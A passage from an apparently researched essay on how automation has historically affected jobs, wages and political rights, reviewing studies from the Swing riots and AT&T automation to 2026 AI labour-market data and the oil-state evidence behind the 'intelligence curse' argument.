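| In the area that gets the robots | −0.39 percentage points | −0.77% | About 6 |
| In the United States as a whole | −0.2 percentage points | −0.42% | 3.3 |

The national losses are smaller than the local ones because people elsewhere also benefit from cheaper goods and from the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate these benefits with a model, so the national figures are less certain. The worst losses were among manual workers in manufacturing, but construction, shops and personal services also lost jobs, since people who lose their wages spend less locally. The areas that later got the most robots had not been doing unusually badly between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that an older decline caused the losses. Other computer equipment had no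 similar negative effect.

Other researchers have found smaller losses, or gains. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced employment among low-skilled workers. Feigenbaum and Gross list several later studies in which automation led firms to employ more people. *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* reports that unemployment did not rise with robot adoption in any of the six countries it covers, including Germany, which has far more robots per worker than France or Italy. That is weak evidence, because the unemployment rate also depends on the state of the economy and leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

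Studies of firms and studies of places can both be right even when their results differ. A car-parts maker that buys robots may win so many orders that it hires 20 people, while its competitors lose those orders and lay off 50. A study of that firm would find 20 new jobs, and a study of the area would find a net loss of 30 if the competitors were nearby. The American results are good evidence that robots hurt particular places between 1990 and 2007, but not enough to show that automation usually reduces employment across a whole country.

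### Riots and votes

English farm labourers used to earn up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In 1830, labourers and local craftsmen began the Captain Swing riots, named after the fictitious leader whose signature appeared on their threatening letters. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year. The army suppressed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

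In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched old newspapers and farm surveys to find out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with the machines and 13.6% of those without them. Winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, but summer unemployment was no different.

Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also used soil type to predict where the machines would go. Soil affected how much wheat farmers grew, and wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. In the simple comparison, each extra machine was associated with about 0.4 more incidents in a parish, while the estimate based on soil was above six. Part of the gap probably comes from machines that the newspapers never mentioned, which would make the simple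 estimate too low. The study provides convincing evidence that machines helped cause the riots, but it doesn't reliably show how many riots each machine caused.

Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, probably because labourers there could leave for other work. The machines caused more unrest where landowners had enclosed common land, leaving labourers with little to live on but wages. The riots helped bring about political reform, including the Reform Act of 1832.

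In modern democracies, people who lose out to machines can vote against the government instead. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied this in western Europe in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. They estimated each person's exposure to robots by predicting what work that person would probably have done before robots spread, then combining this with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the country was adopting robots. Using only current jobs would have missed, for example, a welder who had lost his job to a robot and now drove a van. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for hostility to immigrants, worries about status, and globalisation. An earlier version of the paper, covering 14 countries from 1993 to 2016, found that exposed people were also less satisfied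 with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

Frey, Berger and Chen found in *Political machinery* (2018) that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in parts of America with more exposure to robots. They calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure had not grown in the years just before the election. But many other small influences could also have changed the result, because Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point. The study also compares places rather than people, so it cannot show that the voters who switched were the ones who had lost work to robots.

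It is less clear why these voters turned right when left-wing parties were offering them more money. In the PsyPost article *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suggests that the decline of unions is part of the reason. Gallego and Kurer (2022) note that voters may blame something else for what technology has done to them. According to a summary by IFOW, a British research institute that studies work, the radical right appeals most to people who fear losing their position. People already in hardship are more likely to lose interest in politics, so the worst-affected workers may have less political influence than those who are only worried.

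### Why welfare payments have not been enough

Governments have often paid benefits to workers who lost their jobs, but earlier research suggests that this did little to stop them turning to populist parties. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, proposes that money replaces only part of what they lose. In his model, the yearly payment that would persuade someone to give up her job is

T = M + (N − N′) / α,

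where M is her pay, N is the value she gets from the job's purpose, company and status, N′ is what she could get from those things outside work, and α is the value to her of an extra dollar. Suppose she earns $50,000 and would lose purpose and company worth $8,000 a year to her. She would need $58,000 to leave willingly, so a benefit equal to her whole salary would still leave her worse off.

Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of the workers he classified valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits. A third cared most about purpose, learning or contributing to society, and the rest about company or status. One worker in five said they would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary.

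Three-quarters of workers, though, would leave their jobs in exchange for their full salary or less. In Jacobs's model, most people would gain more from free time than they would lose by giving up the job. People who cared most about status would accept the least, typically 60% of their pay, and more than half said they would use the income to look for other work or start a business. This fits poorly with the common theory that lost status drives populism, although being dismissed may feel very different from accepting an offer to leave.

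The survey's political results give the explanation only limited support. People who expected AI to replace them were not significantly more likely to say they would vote for a right-wing or populist party, whatever they valued about work. However, the link between expecting AI to harm jobs across their industry and being pessimistic about its effect on politics was stronger among people who cared about more than pay. Jacobs stresses that his survey cannot show causation. The results give good reason to think that an income would not replace everything people get from work, but they don't establish why benefits failed to prevent populism in the past.

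### How long workers waited

Transitions were slow partly because firms had to reorganise around the new machines. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* traces why AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching. Operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did, so AT&T had to change its other operations as well as its switchboards. At first, the new equipment paid for itself only in large markets. The delay gave workers elsewhere time to adjust, but it did not help operators whose own city switched overnight.

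In Britain, someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before average wages began to grow again. On Allen's figures, labour's share of income did not return to its late eighteenth-century level until about 1900. Young women recovered much faster after telephone exchanges were automated, because new jobs appeared within the ten years between censuses. Older operators had still not caught up by the end of that decade. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's study, the affected areas were still behind in 2007, when the study period ends.

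Workers recovered soonest when they were young, lived near growing industries and had not spent years learning the job that disappeared. Later growth did little to compensate those who had spent years learning it. A government that wanted to protect them would have had to tax the winners while the change was happening. Colantone points out in a Bocconi University article that this may be easier when workers lose jobs to robots than when they lose them to foreign competition, because the firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and could help pay for the protection.

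### Where the comparison with general AI fails

In each recovery, workers moved into jobs that the new machines could not do. A dial telephone could not type letters, and a threshing machine could not work in a cotton mill. General AI with suitable robots could do both the old jobs and the new ones, so people would get the new jobs only if they were cheaper or customers preferred them. The mechanism that ended Engels' pause would also fail, because owners who could run their factories with AI would never be short of workers.

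To test whether the comparison with telephone operators still holds, researchers could compare people who start work after AI arrives with similar people in places or occupations where it has spread more slowly. If the first group were still behind ten years later, while demand was strong, the precedent would no longer hold. Demand must be strong because weak demand can also stop new jobs from appearing, as it did in the Depression. Mass layoffs alone would not be enough evidence, since most operators' jobs disappeared from a city almost immediately and the next generation still found work.

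A long period of flat wages and high profits would not by itself show that machines no longer needed workers, since Britain went through one and wages later recovered. In Allen's account, they recovered once investment had caught up with the technology and the return on capital had stopped rising. If AI investment reached that stage and wages still did not grow, that would suggest that machines no longer needed workers.

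Both of those tests would take many years, but hiring for new kinds of work could give an earlier answer. If firms kept creating new services but had AI do nearly all the work from the start, including manual work, people would be losing the source of new jobs that earlier generations relied on when machines replaced them. The evidence would be especially strong if this happened across many industries while sales were growing and workers were willing to accept ordinary pay.

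## What AI has done to jobs, pay and productivity so far

The evidence that AI has taken work from people is stronger for young people starting out in occupations such as programming and customer service than for workers as a whole. American workers' share of the economy's income was the smallest on record in late 2026, while companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. But that share had been falling for decades before firms used modern AI, and rising prices account for much of the latest drop.

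### Two measures of labour's share

Labour's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) cites a Commerce Department figure of 49.6% of gross domestic income for the third quarter. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

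The figures differ mainly because they cover different people and different parts of the economy. The Bureau's series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. It excludes government, charities and the value of living in a home one owns. It includes the work of self-employed people, assuming they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. The Commerce figure covers the whole economy but includes only employees' pay and benefits.

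Suppose an economy has an income of $100. Businesses produce $76 of it. They pay their employees $35, and their self-employed owners do work worth $5, so labour's share of business income is 40/76, or about 53%. Government and charities pay their staff another $15, and the last $9 is mostly the value of owner-occupied homes. Employees across the whole economy therefore receive $50, or 50% of total income. Including the owners' work raises the share to 55%.

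The Commerce measure is a poor guide to how workers have fared over the past century. Far more Americans worked for themselves in 1929, on farms and in shops. As their children went to work for employers, employees' share of income rose, whether or not work paid better.

### How much of the fall came before AI

On the Bureau's measure, labour's share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). So roughly three-fifths or more of the fall since 2000 happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

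The Bureau's data also help explain the latest drop. Labour's share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices together. The changes below are for all businesses, including farms.

| Period | Hourly pay | Output per hour | Price of output | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +5.4% | +3.0% | +2.0% | +0.4% |
| 2025 | +4.5% | +2.2% | +2.4% | −0.2% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | +3.5% | +2.1% | +4.7% | −3.3% |

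Productivity grew fastest in 2024, and labour's share did not fall. In the year to mid-2026, productivity growth was ordinary, but pay growth slowed and prices jumped, partly because of energy. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter, or 3.6% excluding food and energy, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. When oil prices rise, American oil companies earn more from each barrel without necessarily paying their workers more.

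From 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 590% in fossil fuels, 303% in computers and electronics, 292% in chemicals (largely drugs) and 270% in information, according to Baker (2026) in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*. The economy grew by 53.5% over the same period, before adjusting for inflation.

Productivity growth didn't speed up in 2026, as it should have if AI had cut labour's share of income by doing much more of the work. AI could still have contributed to the fall in labour's share through rents, because a chip maker that charges more for a scarce product raises prices and profits without making anyone more productive. AI could also be part of the reason pay growth slowed, if employers found workers easier to do without.

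### Profits and data centres

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind record profits largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and slower hiring by companies that took on too many people in the pandemic. On this account, AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer firms. Daco sees no reason why labour's share of income should stop falling at 50% if that continues.

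In October 2026, Krugman argued that investment in data centres crowds out investment that would employ more people. If he is right, AI could hurt workers before it does any of their jobs. A company that borrows $1bn for a data centre competes with housebuilders for the money, which pushes up interest rates. Building the houses would have employed many people, whereas much of the money for a data centre is spent on computers made abroad. American net imports of large computers had reached an annual rate of $450bn by the summer of 2026, up from about $50bn a year through 2023. An imported server adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import.

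Roytburg reports that high interest rates were holding back housing while data centres kept construction and manufacturing growing. That fits Krugman's argument, but rates were also high because tariffs and oil had pushed up inflation. Nobody can say how many jobs were lost because of the data centres without an estimate of how much lower rates would have been if they hadn't been built. Daco and Krugman could both be right, since Daco is describing how AI affects productivity at work and Krugman is describing the investment needed to build it.

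### Weak hiring and low unemployment

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). It fell because people had left the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one), which shrank by a million over the year. Hourly pay rose by 3% and prices by 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought less than a year earlier.

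CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, thinks employers have run out of people to hire. The fall in real pay counts against his explanation, because employers who are short of workers usually have to offer more. Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) point out that many workers get a pay rise by changing jobs, and few are doing so.

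Layoffs are low, which is strong evidence against mass displacement. The biggest job loss Rainey lists for November was 31,000 in leisure and hospitality, where AI can do little of the work. Some graduates may have left the labour force because they could not find work, but retirement and lower immigration would also shrink the labour force.

### Young workers and office jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for AI's effect on employment in the records of ADP, a payroll company. They compared young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI with experienced workers in the same occupations and with young workers in less exposed ones. They also compared people within the same firm, so that one company's bad year would not look like an effect of AI. The paper's first version, from August 2025, found that employment among people aged 22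 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the other groups since late 2022.

A relative fall in employment can be larger than the actual loss of jobs. If a firm employs 10% fewer young programmers and 3% more young people in other work, the relative fall is about 13%. Some of those who would have become programmers may have taken the other jobs, as young women did when AT&T automated its switchboards.

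Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed this research in a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* He notes that studies using CVs and job advertisements have reached similar conclusions about young workers. He also cites evidence that AI replaces people at particular tasks with little effect on total employment, because workers move to other tasks and firms expand elsewhere. In a New York Federal Reserve survey, many more firms using AI planned to retrain staff than had cut jobs.

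Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found even smaller effects in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching and programming, and linked the answers to official records. Chatbots saved their users about 3% of their working time. By the end of 2024, the chatbots had had no measurable effect on pay or hours, and the margin of error ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

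Both results can be right, because a firm that hires fewer graduates may leave the pay and hours of its existing staff unchanged, and existing staff dominate the Danish averages. The Danish records also end before firms made much use of AI agents, which can finish long tasks on their own. They are good evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 but weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

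According to Axios, a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and suggests AI as a possible cause.

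AI probably did not start this decline. ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023, and even in December 2025 only 17% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Interest rates had risen sharply by April 2023, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI is a more plausible reason why the jobs have not come back. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did when borrowing was cheap.

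### Finished projects and replaced jobs

AI's abilities have changed far more than the employment figures. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the percentage of projects on which reviewers judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

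Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $1,000 for a project. An AI attempt costs $20, and having somebody check it costs $150. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer.

| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Projects that freelancers still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1,145 | 97.5% |
| 41.3% | $757 | 58.7% |

Trying AI first costs the client more than ignoring it at the 2025 success rate, but saves 24% at the 2026 rate. It saves money whenever the attempt and the check together cost less than the success rate multiplied by the freelancer's fee, which comes to $413 at the 2026 rate. If the work were so hard to judge that checking cost $450, the client would go straight to the freelancer. At the 2026 rate, orders would have to grow by 70% to give freelancers as much work as before.

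Employees are harder to replace than the index suggests because a job involves more than finishing projects. Someone has to work out what a client wants, notice when the instructions are wrong and take the blame if the result fails. If AI can do 41% of the work of ten analysts, their employer may still be unable to dismiss four of them, since each may be the only person who knows certain clients. The index also includes only work that can be done remotely on a computer, so it covers little of what electricians or nurses do.

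Delay explains part of the gap between AI's abilities and the jobs figures. Most of the employment data for 2026 reflect decisions firms made when the best AI could do far fewer of these projects. Barr notes that electricity took decades to deliver its full gains because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Low layoffs so far are therefore weak evidence about how current models will affect jobs once firms have reorganised.

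### Productivity

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, by only about 0.7% over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of tasks that AI would profitably take over, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 14%.

American productivity has grown much faster than that, though mostly for other reasons. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026) and by 2.1% over the year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

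| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.1% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |

The acceleration of 0.6 percentage points is more than eight times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu expected from AI. But his estimate is for total factor productivity, which leaves out the growth in output per hour that comes from giving workers more equipment. The improvement also began before generative AI. Barr traces it to the pandemic, when labour shortages led firms to buy labour-saving technology and unusually many people started businesses. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as one of several possible reasons why output has recently grown faster than hours.

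An effect as small as the one Acemoglu estimates would be invisible in these data anyway, because quarterly growth in business productivity ranged from −1.0% to 5.2% at annual rates in 2025 alone. Barr cites an estimate from another study that AI will add between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. It could take several years to distinguish even the higher figure from the effects of other causes.

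The forecast's assumptions look weaker than they did in 2024. In his July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Barr describes an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals spent on short writing assignments by 40% and improved the quality by 18%. If AI saved 40% of the time on 2.5% of all working hours, and people used the saved time equally well, output per hour would rise by 1%, which is more than Acemoglu's total for the decade. The gain would be smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking the AI's work.

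### Barr's three scenarios

In February, Barr described three ways AI could affect the economy. In the first, firms adopt it gradually, as they did computers. Some occupations disappear and others grow, unemployment may rise for a while, and real wages eventually go up. The second is a "jobless boom", in which AI agents replace many professionals, and robots and driverless vehicles replace many manual workers. Layoffs soar at first, and later many people stop looking for work. In the third, progress stalls because developers run short of training data, electricity or money. The main danger is then to lenders who financed data centres that do not earn enough, rather than to workers.

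Barr thought that the research available in February best fitted gradual adoption. In July, he still saw little evidence of job losses across the economy, but some evidence that young people were finding it harder to enter certain occupations. The figures for late 2026 are also closer to gradual adoption than to a jobless boom, mainly because layoffs remain low. But a jobless boom could begin with weak hiring, a shrinking labour force and record profits, and the United States has all of these. A stall in AI's abilities now looks the least likely of the three scenarios, although a shortage of money or electricity could still interrupt data centre construction.

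The difference matters to a central bank because lower interest rates can revive hiring after a recession, but they cannot make employers hire people for work that AI does more cheaply. Barr warns that policymakers may struggle to tell these situations apart as they happen.

### How to separate AI from other causes

National totals combine the effects of AI with those of everything else that changed at the same time. Researchers can learn more by comparing firms, occupations and countries, because each cause should affect some of them more than others.

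| Possible cause | What it should look like | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI doing people's work | Firms that use AI heavily produce more per hour and hire fewer people for the tasks it can do | Each firm's AI use, output and hiring by occupation |
| Interest rates | Hiring falls most at firms that rely on borrowing, and recovers after rates fall | Firms' debts and hiring before and after rate changes |
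| Trade | Jobs and pay change most in industries that face import competition or tariffs | Imports and tariffs by industry |
| Market power | Prices rise faster than costs without a matching gain in productivity | Prices, costs and profit margins by firm |
| Business cycle | Hiring weakens in most occupations and recovers with sales | Vacancies and sales across occupations with high and low exposure to AI |

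The first row needs better data on how firms use AI. The Census Bureau's 17% in December 2025 came from businesses of all sizes, while 88% of the mostly large firms surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey said they used AI in at least one part of their business. Neither figure distinguishes a firm with a few chatbot subscriptions from one whose AI agents do half its programming. A record of how many hours of work each firm gives to AI would be much more useful, especially if researchers could link it to payrolls.

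Even then, growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, which would make AI look better for employment than it is. Sudden improvements in AI could help solve this problem. If a new model could do the work of translators but not of interpreters, researchers could compare hiring in the two occupations within the same firms, before and after the model's release. Interest rates and the business cycle would affect both occupations in roughly the same way.

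If interest rates fell and housebuilding recovered but hiring of young office workers did not, expensive borrowing would be a poor explanation for the missing jobs. If labour's share of income also fell in countries that use AI heavily but have little oil and few data centres, energy profits and the American investment boom could not be the whole explanation for its decline. Researchers would then need to look at prices to distinguish the effects of automation from those of market power. Automation should make the affected services cheaper to produce, so prices that stayed high would point to market power.

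## Whether political rights depend on being needed

If AI took most people's work, they could vote themselves an income for as long as their votes counted. Writers who expect an intelligence curse doubt those votes would count for long, because people mostly won political rights when rulers needed their labour, obedience or military service. There is fairly good historical evidence that people gained the vote this way, but much less that they lose it once nobody needs them.

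### Why the rich shared power

A Parliament of wealthy men gave more British men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, even though poorer voters were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that Parliament did this to avoid a revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Paying the poor to stay calm would have cost the rich less, but the poor could not trust them to keep paying once the danger had passed. Economists call this a commitment problem, and the vote addressed it by letting a poor majority set taxes itself.

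Suppose a labourer earns £100 a year. The highest tax the government could collect from the rich would give him another £40. A revolution would leave him with the equivalent of £120 a year, because the fighting destroys much of what the poor seize. The poor are organised enough to revolt this year but may not be next year, and the rich will pay the £40 only in years when the poor could revolt. The labourer values £1 next year at 90p today.

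| Chance that the poor could revolt in any later year | Value to him of payments without the vote, a year | Do the payments prevent a revolution? |
|---|---|---|
| None | £104 | No |
| One in ten | £108 | No |
| One in two | £122 | Yes |
| Certain | £140 | Yes |

The vote is worth £140 a year to him in every row. A movement that can threaten the rich every year can therefore settle for payments, while one that rarely gets the chance has to demand the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. The exact cut-off is somewhat uncertain because Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper.

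If machine soldiers made revolt hopeless both this year and later, the rich in this model would offer neither payments nor votes. But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote back once people have it. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by arguing that people are harder to exclude after they have formed parties. Yet France's rulers, who gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850. They lost power in a coup in 1851. The assumption that the vote can't be taken back matters most for the argument about AI, and the theory does not test it.

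### What the Swing riots changed

The Swing riots, which threshing machines helped to cause, fell mostly between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on Grey's reform. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies, and checked whether voters near the riots had moved towards the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform.

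Each extra riot raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by about half a percentage point. On that estimate, the riots explain about five of the nearly 14 points that the reformers gained nationally. Before most of the riots had happened, they did not predict who won in 1830, so they probably were not just more common in places that already favoured reform.

Aidt and Franck also used the fact that the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, in Kent. When they predicted the number of riots near a constituency from how many days' walk it was from Sevenoaks, their estimate of the effect was about five times as large. This estimate is less reliable, because distance by road predicts the riots only weakly after allowing for latitude and longitude.

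The rioters were farm labourers, and they did not get the vote. The 1832 Act gave it to men with more property, raising the electorate from 2–3% of England's population to 4–6%. Fear of the poor seems to have persuaded the rich to share power with the middle class. This supports the claim that unrest can bring about reform, but in the theory the people who threaten revolt are the ones who get the vote.

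Parliament also faced pressures other than riots. In March 1831, before the election, MPs had passed an early version of the bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced the MPs more than violence did. Riots in towns had some effect but rural riots had none, perhaps because most MPs did not live in the places they represented. Some MPs also had a selfish motive, since the bill gave their counties more seats. With a majority of one, any of these influences could have decided the result.

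People can sign petitions without having jobs, so peaceful pressure might survive automation. It is hard to know how much it would achieve without the threat of riots, because the British MPs who read petitions in 1831 also knew that people were rioting.

Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of what caused democracy and what AI might do to those causes, is more doubtful, noting that countries with more privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Gun ownership is a poor test of the theory, though. Sweden's conservatives gave way in 1918 to labour protests during an economic crisis, and nobody has suggested that the protesters could have outgunned the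 army.

### Votes for soldiers

Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) begin with a problem this creates. A government can force a man into the army but cannot easily make him fight hard. He has more reason to fight hard if victory will make him better off. The rich can promise him money, but they may stop paying when peace looks secure. If they give him the vote, he can hold them to their promise.

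In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the rich concede nothing when they would lose little from defeat. When defeat would be ruinous, promises of money are enough, because the rich can't risk losing their soldiers' trust and both groups know it. The rich concede the vote when the danger is in between. Ticchi and Vindigni use Prussia, which had enemies on several sides, as their example of extreme danger. It abolished serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon crushed its army, and moved to mass conscription soon afterwards. Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and pensions for old and disabled people in 1889, while a Prussian elite kept most of the power. Britain was safer because it was surrounded by sea, and near the end of the First World War it expanded its electorate from 8 million to 21 million.

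These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, because it is easy to decide afterwards how much danger a country was in. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested it in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*. They estimated the chance, in any given year from the early nineteenth century onwards, that a country where some men still could not vote would extend the vote to more of them.

| | At peace | At war |
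|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Conscription had no clear effect on extensions of the vote unless conscripts were in danger. It also did not lead to reforms that gave the vote only to women, or to other democratic reforms, such as making governments answer to parliaments. Ingesson and colleagues think this points to a bargain with the men who had to fight. If rulers had instead feared armed men coming home, they would probably have made wider reforms, and just after wars. The data include only 47 extensions of the vote, so a few big wars could account for much of the pattern.

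During the Vietnam War, many Americans argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age to 18. The draft ended two years later, but eighteen-year-olds kept the vote. British men also kept theirs after Britain stopped conscripting them in the early 1960s. So people can keep a right for decades after the need that helped them win it has gone. But these governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, and with general AI they might not.

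### Taxes on the rich

Other gains from mass warfare were less lasting. Before 1914, no country taxed high incomes at more than 10%, according to the political scientist Kenneth Scheve in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. During and just after the First World War, top rates passed 70% in countries that had raised mass armies. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that people wanted the rich to give up money because others had risked their lives.

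In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied two centuries of inheritance taxes and found very strong evidence that mass armies raised them, but little evidence that wider voting did. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's expectation that poor voters will tax the rich. However, voters can help themselves in other ways. In the thirty years after 1870, as more British men got the vote, the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% to 100%.

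Wars also leave governments with huge debts, which could explain the taxes without any popular demand for fairness. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, avoids this problem by comparing places within Britain, which all shared the same national debt. He mapped the home addresses of nearly 840,000 men who died in the First World War. For each extra percentage point of a constituency's conscripts who had died, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote in elections between 1918 and 1935. MPs from the worst-hit places were also more likely to vote for taxing the rich more heavily, and this difference was larger among Conservatives. Tchaouchev thinks debt probably mattered too. He also mentions a study of Germany in which local war deaths were associated with support for the extreme right, so sacrifice does not reliably turn voters against the rich.

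Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that even mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase. The owners of general AI would have far greater resources than any earlier elite.

EuropeNow's review of Scheve and Stasavage's book *Taxing the Rich* describes how high taxes on the rich lost support as memories of the world wars faded. Canadians for Tax Fairness, summarising the same book, add that modern wars need fewer soldiers, so the argument that the rich should pay more to match soldiers' sacrifices no longer persuades people. Voters let these taxes fall even though they kept all their political rights. An income that people won while they were needed could shrink in the same way, even if elections continued.

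### Oil and governments that don't need taxpayers

Governments with large oil revenues are the nearest thing to a real test of what happens when rulers don't need to tax people's work. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those dependent on oil exports were less democratic than others with similar incomes, and not only in the Middle East. Ross suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support, and fund police and soldiers. He also suggested that oil makes a country richer without the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

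Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). An oil state may be a dictatorship for reasons that long predate its oil. They therefore followed each country over time, as far back as 1800 where possible, to see whether it became less democratic as it grew more dependent on oil or minerals. They found that it generally did not, and some results suggested that resources helped democracy.

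Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo had treated two different periods as one. Until about the 1970s, foreign companies ran most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the money. Governments then took over the oilfields or forced the companies to pay far more. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after this change.

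The reply is convincing because it explains both sets of results, and because money a ruler never receives can hardly free him from depending on taxpayers. It means the comparison with AI depends on who gets the income. A government that owned or heavily taxed its AI companies would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. If the companies kept the money, or were based abroad, the government would be short of revenue and would have to raise it elsewhere.

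Von Knebel describes another explanation, from the political scientist Carles Boix. Rich people who can move their wealth abroad have less to fear from voters, because voters know that high taxes would drive the money away. An oilfield can't be moved, so its owners have more reason to resist democracy. It is unclear whether the owners of AI would have more or less reason to resist it, since software can be moved abroad in seconds but data centres can't.

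Most of the research on oil concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, rather than democracies that collapsed. Norway already had firm democratic institutions when companies found oil there in 1969. Its constitution dated from 1814, its governments had been answerable to parliament since 1884, and by 1913 both men and women could vote. Politicians had to win elections to control the oil money, and courts, newspapers and rival parties could watch how they spent it.

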